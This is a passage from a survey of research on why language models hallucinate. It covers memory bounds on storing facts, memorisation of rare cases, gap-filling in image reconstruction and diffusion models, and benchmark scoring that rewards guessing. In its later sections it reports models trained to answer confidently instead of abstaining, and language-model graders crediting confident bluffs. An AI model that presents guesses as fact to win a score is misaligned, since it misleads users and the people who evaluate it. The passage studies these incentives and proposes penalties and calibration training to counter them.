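Guo and Li's closed world leaves out facts that are true but missing from the training data. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, combine missing facts and limited memory in one bound. Suppose there are N questions, each with C equally likely answers. A model sees the answers to M of them, stores B bits of information about those answers, and must answer every question. Its error rate is at least

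(M/N) · δ\*(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/C)

The second term covers guesses about unseen facts, the gap in the data that the singleton rate estimates. The first covers facts that the model saw but stored too imprecisely. Here δ\*(r) is the lowest possible error rate with r bits per fact. It is the value of δ that solves

r = log₂ C + δ log₂ δ + (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ) − δ log₂(C − 1)

for r between 0 and log₂ C. With more memory than that, the error rate on seen facts can be zero. The formula charges nothing for recording which questions the model has seen, so the real cost would be higher.

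With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes log₂ 10 bits per fact, or about 3.3. If a model has seen the answers to 1,000 of 5,000 questions but can store only 640 bits, it will be wrong on at least 53% of the seen questions and 90% of the unseen ones, or 83% overall. With four times the memory, the minimum error rate on seen questions falls to 10%, but the overall rate falls only to 74% because most questions are still unseen.

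A model with 160 bits for 500 facts could also store 48 of them exactly and guess the others, for about 93 correct answers. By storing all 500 imprecisely, it could get up to 174 right, so maximising accuracy favours imprecise storage. But a model with 48 exact facts could abstain on everything else and make no errors. The imprecise model would give at least 326 wrong answers, with no sign of which they were.

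Wang and colleagues tested this by teaching models to associate random names with digits from 0 to 9. They used LoRA adapters of different ranks, where a higher rank means proportionally more trainable parameters. For Qwen3-8B, the error rates on facts it had been taught were:

| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
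| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Errors rose with the number of facts, and larger adapters delayed the rise. For a second model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, errors on names it had never seen stayed near 90%, the rate expected from guessing. After learning 512 facts, it was wrong on 3.5% of direct questions but 15.2% of paraphrased ones, which showed that it had stored the facts weakly.

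The researchers also created sets of questions in which each stored fact determined ten answers. For 8,192 questions, this reduced the error rate from 44.7% to 9.1%. For 28,672 questions, the error rate was still 56.3%, although the model had only 2,868 independent facts to learn. This is higher than the 44.7% error rate for 8,192 separate facts, so deriving answers from shared facts must have caused additional errors.

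Like Guo and Li's adapters, these networks may not have been full. Even the rank-4 adapter on Qwen3-8B had about 3 million parameters, while the answers to the 28,672 questions take up only 95,000 bits. Each fact appeared only 20 times in that model's training, as two sentences repeated over ten passes. Many of the errors could therefore come from interference between facts or too little training. Wang and colleagues treat rank as only a rough stand-in for memory.

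### Whether large models have room to spare

Estimates of how much a network can store vary with the material and the training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and measured about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. The earlier figure of 3.6 bits from Morris and colleagues came from random strings, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for random labels.

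A model's capacity depends more on the number of parameters than on the precision of each one. Morris and colleagues found that doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, reducing precision to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but reducing it to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

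One objection to this view is that models may have enough memory for the facts they need. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, and many current models are far larger. But the 2-bit figure assumes that a model is trained on every fact about 1,000 times, and capacity for useful facts falls sharply when they are mixed with junk text.

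Guo and Li reply that the memory available for arbitrary facts is much smaller than the parameter count implies, because facts share the network with grammar, reasoning and other skills. If the facts are independent of these patterns, then

bits about facts ≤ total bits learned − bits about general patterns

Models tend to learn general patterns and common statements first, and regularisation further limits memorisation. As evidence, the researchers cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters correctly answered only about 40% of questions about people who appeared four times in training, and a model with 7.2 million parameters fabricated nearly all its answers.

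The larger model probably had enough space, however. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store more than 1,200 bits per profile, whereas the details in one of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies amount to fewer than 50. Four appearances may have been too few for training to store the facts. Guo and Li can call this a small effective budget, because they define the budget as the information a model actually retains. But by that definition, a small budget is partly another name for poor recall. The theorem explains what form the errors take, but not why the model retained so little.

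*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides better evidence that size limits factual knowledge. It tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on facts that a model can't work out from other knowledge. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Newer models were not significantly better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved rapidly on reasoning tests. We would expect this if better training methods can't reduce the space that facts take up. But larger models may also learn more from each appearance of a fact, so the results don't separate the effect of storage space from that of more efficient learning.

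### Why accuracy on rare cases requires memorisation

If training discourages memorisation, rare cases should suffer most. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a mathematical argument for this, using classifiers that assign a label to each example. The degree to which a model memorises an example's label is

P(correct label, trained with the example) − P(correct label, trained without it)

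A model might have a 90% chance of giving Renshaw's birthday correctly if its training data include the obituary, and a 1 in 365 chance if they don't, so it has memorised the date almost entirely.

Feldman treats data as a mixture of many small groups, such as photographs of one bird species from an unusual angle. In a set of n examples, some groups appear only once. One such group may make up about 1/n of all future cases, which makes its label worth learning, while another may be so rare that it will probably never appear again. The learner can't tell from a single example which kind of group it has seen, and if it ignores all single examples, it loses the useful ones. The most accurate strategy is therefore to memorise them all, including many that will never be useful.

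A learner can lose substantial accuracy by not fitting examples that are the only one from their group. Feldman considers 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common group is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one from their group. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible rate, which is about 15% when there are ten equally common labels.

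*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorisation may have a further benefit, because a model can combine rare features it has memorised. Neither benefit applies to Renshaw's birthday, which is useful only if someone asks about it. But a developer can't know which birthdays people will ask about, so storing them all is still useful for a model that must answer from memory. Guo and Li's theorem describes the errors that follow when the model can't store them all.

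### Predictions for retrieval

If limited memory causes hallucination, letting a model retrieve documents should reduce it, because the facts no longer have to fit in the weights. Guo and Li draw this conclusion. They also expect extra fine-tuning on arbitrary facts to help, by giving those facts a larger share of the memory. Retrieval should help most with rare facts like Renshaw's birthday, and least with facts that the model has seen often or can work out.

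Giving a model a search tool limited to its own training data could help distinguish this explanation from the one based on missing facts. The tool could correct errors about facts that were in the data but that the model failed to store, but not errors about facts the data never contained. In the earlier example with 640 bits, perfect retrieval of the 1,000 seen answers would reduce the minimum overall error rate from 83% to 72%, and the remaining errors would all concern unseen facts.

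Retrieval can also introduce new errors, since the system may find the wrong document or the model may misuse the right one. Wang and colleagues put many facts into the prompts of Kimi-K2 and GLM-5, then asked about facts near the middle, using different wording. The models made more errors as the number of facts grew. The researchers present this only as an analogy to limited memory, but it suggests that a few relevant documents may help more than a large collection.

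## The view that models fill in what the input leaves out

Adding a document to a prompt can prevent a false answer by supplying information missing from the question. Another view of hallucination is that when an input fits many possible answers, a model fills the gap with whatever its training data make probable, which may be false. This idea comes from research on images, where it has an exact mathematical form.

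### Enlarging a face

In early image research, hallucination was a technique rather than a fault. Faces in surveillance footage may be only 12 pixels wide and 16 high, and *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) describes a way to enlarge them to 96 by 128. Each pixel in the small image records only the average brightness of 64 pixels in the large one, so the input provides 192 equations for 12,288 unknown pixels. For faces this small, the researchers combined three slightly shifted copies of each face, but that still makes only 576 equations.

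Their method takes the missing detail from a collection of training faces:

1. For each position in the enlarged image, it finds the training face whose small version looks most similar at that position.
2. It copies how sharply the brightness of that face changes there at full resolution.
3. It calculates the image that best fits both the averages in the input and the copied changes.

The enlarged faces had clear eyebrows and lips, although the input contained little evidence of them. Once it had about 5,000 training images, the method beat a standard way of smoothing between pixels on almost all of the 100 test faces, which were enlarged fourfold. It did worse than the standard method on outdoor scenes and other miscellaneous pictures.

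A general preference for smooth images can't replace this knowledge of faces. Baker and Kanade showed in *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2000) that the input constrains the result less as the enlargement grows, and that a preference for smoothness then produces a blur.

Baker and Kanade wrote that the extra pixels were "in effect, hallucinated", and acknowledged that enlargement adds no new information. They also expected people who looked at the enlarged picture to be much more confident about whether they had seen the person before. They counted this as an advantage, but viewers would become more confident without any new evidence.

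### Many originals for one measurement

The smallest version of the problem has two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a camera that records only their average. If the average is 0.5, the original may have been (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or any other pair that sums to 1. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each:

P(original | measurement) ∝ P(measurement | original) × P(original)

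The last factor is the prior, which is how probable each original was before the measurement. All these pairs fit the measurement perfectly, so the middle factor is the same for each and the prior alone decides between them. Suppose that, among training pairs with this average, 60% are (0, 1), 30% are (1, 0) and 10% are (0.5, 0.5). A method can then use the prior in several ways:

| How the method chooses | Result | How often it is right |
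|---|---|---|
| Most probable pair | (0, 1) every time | 60% |
| Random sampling from the probabilities | Each pair at its rate in the data | 46% |
| Smallest average squared error | (0.35, 0.65) every time | Never |

As in the earlier pronoun example, always choosing the most probable option amplifies the common pattern, while sampling reproduces the pattern without amplifying it but makes more mistakes. Minimising the squared error produces a pair that never occurs in the training data. A model can therefore make errors when it fills a gap, whether or not it amplifies a pattern.

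The prompt "Ida Renshaw was born on" leaves the same kind of gap if the model has not stored her birthday.

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, applied this reasoning to medical scanners, which compute an image from indirect measurements. They split any image into two components:

image = measured component + null component

The measurements determine the measured component but not the null component. In the two-pixel example, the measured component gives both pixels the average, and the null component holds each pixel's difference from it. The pair (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, 0.5), and the pair (1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5). If the original was (0, 1) and a method returns (1, 0), the entire error is in the null component. Comparing the result with the measurement doesn't reveal this error, because (1, 0) also averages 0.5.

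Bhadra and colleagues therefore define hallucinations separately for each component. Researchers can find hallucinations in the measured component using only the measurements, but they need the true object to find those in the null component. Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations in language differ in a similar way, since rereading the prompt exposes only the intrinsic kind.

A method can also leave the null component at zero, which gives (0.5, 0.5) in the example. By Bhadra and colleagues' definition, this result contains no hallucination, because the method has added nothing to what was measured. This is the closest equivalent to abstaining, but the image may still be badly wrong because it lacks everything the measurements missed.

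The researchers tested three reconstruction methods on simulated brain scans that used a third of the usual measurements. One was a neural network trained on 2,500 scans of adults. The other two used no training images. One of these penalised abrupt changes in brightness, and the other relied on the structure of an untrained network. On new scans of adults, the trained network made visibly smaller errors in the null component, while the other two smoothed away fine detail. On scans of children with epilepsy, the trained network lost this advantage and added false structures. The children's scans also came from different machines, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change was due to anatomy.

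In one of the adult scans, all three methods produced the same false structure, which came from noise in the measurements rather than from any prior. An error in the output therefore does not by itself show that a method filled a gap wrongly.

### Features found in noise

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) looked for gap-filling inside transformers. They argue that transformers impose familiar structure on inputs that lack it, that they do this more as the input becomes less orderly, and that this leads to hallucination.

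Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, few of them active at once. If x is the activity at one layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

where each d is a fixed direction, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the total activity of the features. Researchers often call a feature a concept if it responds to one recognisable kind of thing, such as dogs.

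In the first experiment, Suresh and colleagues gave 1.3 million images of random noise to the vision part of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They trained a separate autoencoder on the activity in each of its 12 layers. They then used 50,000 real photographs to see what the resulting features responded to. A feature counted as interpretable if the labels of the 16 photographs that activated it most were close in meaning. Many features met this standard, including ones for sharks, elephants and jack-o'-lanterns, although the autoencoders had been trained only on noise.

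Some features also affected what the network recognised. Suresh and colleagues added a feature artificially while the network processed 32 unrelated photographs, and counted the feature as steerable only if the network's label changed to match it in all 32. Fewer features passed this test, and most of them were in the early and middle layers.

These results show that noise activates parts of the network that also respond to real objects, but not that the network treats noise as a picture of a shark. Training on photographs has shaped all the directions available to the network, so even meaningless activity may vary along directions useful for recognising sharks. Repeating the analysis with random directions in the same network would show how often this happens by chance.

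The second experiment used autoencoders trained on ordinary photographs and text, then scrambled the input. For text, the researchers cut passages into pieces and shuffled them before giving them to the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia. The effect was largest in layer 9:

| Length of the shuffled pieces | Average number of active features |
|---|---|
| Not shuffled | 68 |
| 30 words | 71 |
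| 10 words | 80 |
| 6 words | 91 |
| 2 words | 130 |
| 1 word | 149 |

Shuffling single words activated 81 extra features. In photographs, shuffling squares of 28 by 28 pixels activated 38 extra features in layer 6, a rise of only 4%, from 966 to 1,004. In every other layer of the image network, the increase was below 8 features.

A higher count may mean that the network is inferring more, as Suresh and colleagues believe. But the autoencoder learned to describe ordinary activity with few features, so it may need more to describe activity unlike anything in its training, whether or not the network is inferring more. The image counts are particularly hard to interpret. Even an ordinary photograph activated nearly 1,000 features, though the network's activity at any one position consists of only 768 numbers, so it is doubtful that each feature represents a separate idea.

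In one result, the number of active features in layer 6 did help to predict which ordinary, unscrambled photographs CLIP would label wrongly. The AUC was 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CLIP made more errors on scrambled photographs, but the count predicted them slightly less well, with an AUC of 0.61.

### Predicting and reducing false summaries

Suresh and colleagues then had Gemma 2B-IT, a small assistant model, summarise 1,006 articles. A second model scored each summary from 0 to 1 for content the article did not support. The researchers fitted a linear formula to predict this score from the features that were active while Gemma processed the article. On articles left out of the fitting, features from layer 11 explained 27% of the variation in scores and predicted whether a score would be above or below the median with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Features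 from layer 18 did no better than chance.

This is a real signal, since it is available before Gemma writes anything. But it leaves 73% of the variation unexplained, and it may partly reflect which articles are hard to summarise. If sports reports contain many easily confused names, a feature for football would predict hallucination without causing it.

To test for a cause, the researchers switched off the ten of layer 11's 16,384 features that mattered most to the prediction. Among the 252 articles with the worst summaries, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. In one case, Gemma had written that a review of care for older people in Wales would finish by the end of 2023 and was the first of its kind, neither of which was in the article. With the features off, it wrote only that the passage was about the review and named the commissioner in charge.

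The fall is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers selected these summaries for their high scores. Almost any disturbance to Gemma would have produced different summaries, and some would have scored better by chance. Switching off ten random features would have measured this effect, but Suresh and colleagues report no such comparison. The score also reflects faults other than fabrication. One summary of an article about a boy with cancer scored badly because it was vague, saying only that his story was a reminder to stay positive.

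Summarising is also an odd test of a theory about incomplete input, because the article contains everything a summary needs. The theory applies here only if Gemma failed to extract some of that information and then filled the gap this left inside the network.

The results were mixed on a different task, recalling facts. The same approach predicted errors on TriviaQA's trivia questions with an AUC of 0.71, slightly better than the best rival method at 0.69. Features from the first layer reached 0.66, which suggests that much of the signal came from the question's wording or subject rather than from structure that Gemma inferred later. On CoQA, where a model answers questions about a given passage, the approach reached only 0.54, compared with 0.66 for the best rival.

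The models in these experiments had at most about 2 billion parameters, and Suresh and colleagues leave open how their findings apply to models with 10 billion or more.

### Values between the clusters

Image generators offer a more controlled test, because researchers can specify the true distribution exactly. Many are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise added to training images. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over 1,000 steps. Without a written prompt, the input contains no information about the picture, so the model has to supply all of it.

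In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on single numbers instead of images. The 50,000 training numbers came from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre, so it should practically never occur. Yet when the model generated 100 million numbers, some fell in the gaps between the curves. The researchers call this mode interpolation, where a mode is one of the clusters in the data.

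The cause is a sudden jump that the network has to learn. Suppose that only the clusters at 1 and 2 exist, that both are equally common and that each is a single point. If x is a noisy value and s is the standard deviation of the noise, the best estimate of the original is

1 + 1/(1 + e^(−(x − 1.5)/s²))

Early in the process, when s is 0.5, this estimate rises from 1.45 to 1.55 as x goes from 1.45 to 1.55. Near the end, when s is 0.1, it rises from 1.01 to 1.99 over the same interval. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, so a real network may return 1.3 and 1.7 instead of 1.01 and 1.99, and a number that reaches this region can end up between the clusters.

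When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's function with the exact one, the false values disappeared, which is strong evidence that the imperfect fit caused them. More training data and greater distance between clusters also made them rarer. In a grid of 25 clusters, the model produced false values only between nearest neighbours.

The researchers then trained a model on simple pictures with three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon. Each shape had a 50% chance of appearing and never appeared more than once in a picture. About 5% of the pictures the model generated repeated a shape, such as a square. Here the blending seemed to take place in the network's internal representation, where pictures with two squares lay between pictures with a square higher up and pictures with one lower down. A model trained on 5,000 photographs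 of hands generated some hands with missing or extra fingers. Mode interpolation is a plausible explanation for the fingers, but the researchers inferred it by analogy with the squares and did not measure it directly.

These false outputs arise because the network has smoothed over a sharp boundary, not because it has amplified a common pattern. The true distribution gives them a probability of practically zero. But amplification can follow. When the researchers trained new models on the output of earlier ones, the share of pictures with repeated shapes grew with each generation, because one model's mistake became a pattern in the next model's data.

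Mode interpolation is harder to apply to language. A language model picks from a list of separate words and can't output a blend of 14 March and 3 June, so any blending would have to occur in its internal representations. Aithal and colleagues also define a hallucination as an output that the true distribution could not produce. That definition suits images, where a convincing portrait of someone who does not exist is not a hallucination, but it can miss a false birthday that is plausible.

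### Correct symbols in wrong combinations

Image models can also fill in writing wrongly, so that every letter looks right but the word does not exist. Lu, Wang and colleagues attribute this to networks that fill in each part of an image almost independently of the rest (*Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, 2025).

In one test, each training image showed a row of 8 or 16 parentheses containing an even number of left ones and an even number of right ones. If someone covers a single parenthesis, the others determine it, but if two are covered, the rest of the row gives no clue to either one alone. Lu and colleagues sorted the generated images into four groups:

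- Invalid images contained unreadable symbols.
- Hallucinations contained clear symbols that broke the rule.
- Copies matched a training image.
- Extrapolations followed the rule and were not in the training data.

The model quickly learned to draw parentheses. But when it had to draw 16 in a row, about half of its images broke the rule until the end of training, the rate expected if it chose each parenthesis at random. With 8 in a row, it eventually memorised training images, but 25% of its output still broke the rule.

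A second test used images of four handwritten digits in which the top two had the same sum as the bottom two, as in 2 + 9 = 7 + 4. There are 670 such combinations, and the researchers kept 200 of them out of the training data. A U-Net, a common type of image network, followed the rule in 20.6% of its images, and a transformer did so in about 90%. But fewer than 0.5% of the images from either network showed a correct combination absent from the training data. Four digits picked at random would form one of the 200 missing combinations 2% of the time. The transformer's high accuracy therefore came from repeating combinations from its training data, not from learning to add.

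To find out which parts of an image the networks were using, Lu and colleagues defined the local dependency ratio. It measures how much of the output's response in one region, after squaring, comes from small changes to the input in that same region. A ratio of 1 means that the region's output doesn't depend on the rest of the image. For the digit in the top-left corner, the U-Net's ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout training. The transformer's ratio also began high, then fell at about the time its accuracy rose.

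Unlike a trigram model, both of Lu and colleagues' networks could use the whole input, so their architecture did not force them to work locally. The researchers proved that training itself can make a simple two-layer network work locally. If every symbol is equally common and any two are independent, a network with small initial weights first learns to treat each symbol separately. Once it does so completely, the training signal that would make it consider other symbols disappears.

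Letters in real words are not independent, so the proof doesn't cover them. But when the researchers trained models on images of 1,000 English words or 1,000 Chinese characters, the output went through the same stages, from blurred shapes to clear but meaningless combinations and finally to copies.

A network that treats symbols separately can reproduce the frequency of each one exactly and still produce nonsense. In the parenthesis test, left and right parentheses are equally common in the data, and they stay equally common when the model chooses each one at random. The model doesn't exaggerate anything, but it fails to follow the rule that connects left parentheses to right ones.

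### False completions and correct generalisation

A model also fills gaps when it gets new cases right, such as forming the plural of a newly coined noun. Lu and colleagues' categories show the difficulty, because an extrapolation and a hallucination are both clear images that were absent from the training data. They differ in whether they follow the rule about sums or parentheses, which the researchers knew but the networks had not learned.

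The term "inferred structure" therefore does not distinguish hallucination from generalisation. Baker and Kanade's method added eyebrows in the same way whether or not they matched the person's own, and its success depended on how closely the new image resembled the training faces. Suresh and colleagues' count of active features has the same limitation, because ordinary text also activates dozens of features, and a model presumably needs them to interpret the text correctly.

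What matters is how far the input and the true patterns narrow down the missing part. If a method always picks the most probable completion and its probabilities are correct, its chance of being right is

max P(completion | input)

This is close to 1 for the plural of a new noun, 0.6 for the two pixels and 1/365 for a stranger's birthday. A model can also assign the wrong probabilities, as the scanner network did for children and the digit networks did for new sums. Better learning would correct those errors, but it would not make a stranger's birthday easier to predict.

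This view explains where false completions come from, but not why a model presents them as fact. Bhadra and colleagues' scanner could leave the null component at zero, and a language model could reply that the prompt doesn't determine the answer. Whether it does depends partly on what its developers reward.

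## The view that training and tests reward guessing

Most tests give a model credit for correct answers but none for admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models still hallucinate after post-training. This is the second half of their argument, after the theorems about pretraining. *Nature* published the revised version of their paper in April 2026.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

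On a typical test, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Suppose the model's best answer has a probability q of being correct. Then:

- The expected score for answering is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q.
- The score for abstaining is 0, so answering is better whenever q is above zero.

A blind guess at Ida Renshaw's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores.

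This scoring also rewards amplification, because a model gets the highest expected score by always giving the most probable answer, such as "he" for each of the 100 professors in the earlier example.

A test can discourage guessing by deducting λ points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then q − λ(1 − q), which is positive only if q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the test must set λ/(1 + λ) equal to t, which gives

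λ = t/(1 − t)

The table shows the expected score for three answers under different thresholds. Abstaining always scores 0.

| Threshold t | Penalty λ | Answer with q = 95% | Answer with q = 70% | Guess at a birthday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.99 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −2.99 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.50 | −2.00 | −8.97 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the best policy is to abstain on all 100 professors. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a misprint, because a penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile above 67% confidence.) For birthdays, a penalty of more than 1/364 of a point is enough to give blind guesses a negative expected score.

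Some exams for people work this way. Kalai and colleagues mention India's JEE, an entrance exam for engineering colleges, and earlier versions of the American SAT.

### What common tests reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade each response as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's software patch works by running a set of tests. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades responses on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, the grading instructions may place "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains hallucinations. Several of the ten use language models as graders, and these sometimes mark a confident bluff as correct, which further increases the reward for guessing.

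Accuracy can hide a large difference in errors. In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it makes almost three times as many errors. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of 1 point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51, so both would do worse than a model that always abstained.

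The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so this comparison can't show what made o4-mini answer nearly everything. The survey of benchmarks shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but not that they act on it. Experiments that vary a model's training provide better evidence.

### How training can teach guessing

Instruction tuning may encourage guessing through its examples. If an example response gives Renshaw's birthday and the model never stored the date in pretraining, log-loss rewards the model for stating something it had no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, an old Google model. They asked the model each question 170 times, using ten prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if it never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned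 the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and fell as it learned the rest. Accuracy changed almost linearly with the number of facts learned. Learning unknown facts that made up 10% of the training set lowered it by about 0.8 percentage points, and learning the same number of known facts raised it by about 0.7. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question absent from the fine-tuning data. When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on the facts the model had known best fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% after 50 passes.

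In another run, half of the facts were unknown, and the researchers replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". At the early peak, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Correct answers fell from 43.0% to about 36% of all questions, and wrong answers fell from 57.0% to about 22%. Further training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

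Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to answer without relying on what it knew. New facts might also have interfered with old ones. The last experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because replacing the answers also removed the new facts. The researchers used only one model, but they cite other studies with similar results and note that Meta took the problem into account when choosing examples for Llama 3.

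Later research supports both explanations. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews a study in which models answered unfamiliar questions the way unfamiliar questions were answered in their fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning examples that answer such questions with "I don't know" should teach models to abstain. In another study it reviews, newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts, a form of amplification that could directly produce false statements.

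Reinforcement learning offers a cleaner test of the scoring argument, because researchers can change the reward and keep everything else the same. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of two rewards. The binary reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstention. The three-way reward differed only in giving 0 for abstention. The table gives averages over four sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt.

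| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without documents** | | | |
| Before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| **With documents** | | | |
| Before this training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

As the scoring argument predicts, the binary reward eliminated abstention when the model had no documents, and wrong answers rose by more than twice as much as correct ones. With documents, the binary reward reduced errors as well, presumably because the model learned to find answers in them. The model still almost never abstained when it failed to find an answer, which supports Kalai and colleagues' claim that a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess.

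The three-way reward cut errors by more than half in both settings. Accuracy was lower than with the binary reward, by 5.7 percentage points without documents and 7.8 with them.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state them in the prompt, which makes it an open-rubric test. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if more than, say, 75% confident, along with the points for a correct answer, an error and an abstention. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best if it is high and a bold one if it is low. Stating the penalty means that a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting its answers. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and testers can check for it by comparing accuracy and errors across thresholds, without asking the model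 for a probability.

They want established benchmarks to adopt open rubrics, so that developers can't treat hallucination as a separate, less important score. The thresholds could be somewhat arbitrary as long as every model is given them.

The journal version tests the proposal on SimpleQA. Lecture notes by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, describe an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The code released with the article, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, covers all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and several instructions about abstaining. All four models abstained more often when the prompt offered partial credit for abstaining.

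The experiment also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. The system asked a model each question twice and had the same model judge whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer, and otherwise it replied "I don't know". This lowered both the hallucination rate and accuracy. The modified models scored better than the originals with the open rubric but worse with the usual hidden one, which would have given a developer a reason to reject the improvement.

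The scores reversed partly because a test that credits abstention tends to favour a model that abstains when its answers are unreliable. The more informative result is that instructions alone changed how often the models abstained. The double check catches only unstable guesses, and a model may give the same false answer twice if a common fact has overshadowed a rare one.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models abstained only slightly more as the stated penalty rose, far too little to keep their scores from collapsing on GPQA and on HLE, a collection of very hard exam questions. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. But scores on HLE improved when the researchers applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. This suggests that the stated confidence contained useful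 information but did not affect the models' decisions to answer.

### Training for calibrated answers

If instructions alone are not enough, developers can train a model to follow them. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, put a different confidence threshold, t, in each training prompt and used the matching penalty of t/(1 − t). An earlier team had tried this, but its model behaved the same at every threshold.

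He and colleagues traced the failure to a standard step in the training algorithm, which compares several responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses abstain and four are wrong. If the penalty for an error is 1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each abstention gets +1 and each error gets −1. If the penalty is 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the results are the same. The size of the penalty affects the results only in groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions, and these were rare.

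The researchers removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, where large penalties could destabilise training. With these changes, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but its accuracy was still below the 90% target. These averages imply that correct answers fell from roughly 55% of all questions to 41%, while wrong answers fell from roughly 26% to 10%.

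Another approach keeps the answer and trains the model to attach an accurate probability to it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

correct − (c − correct)²

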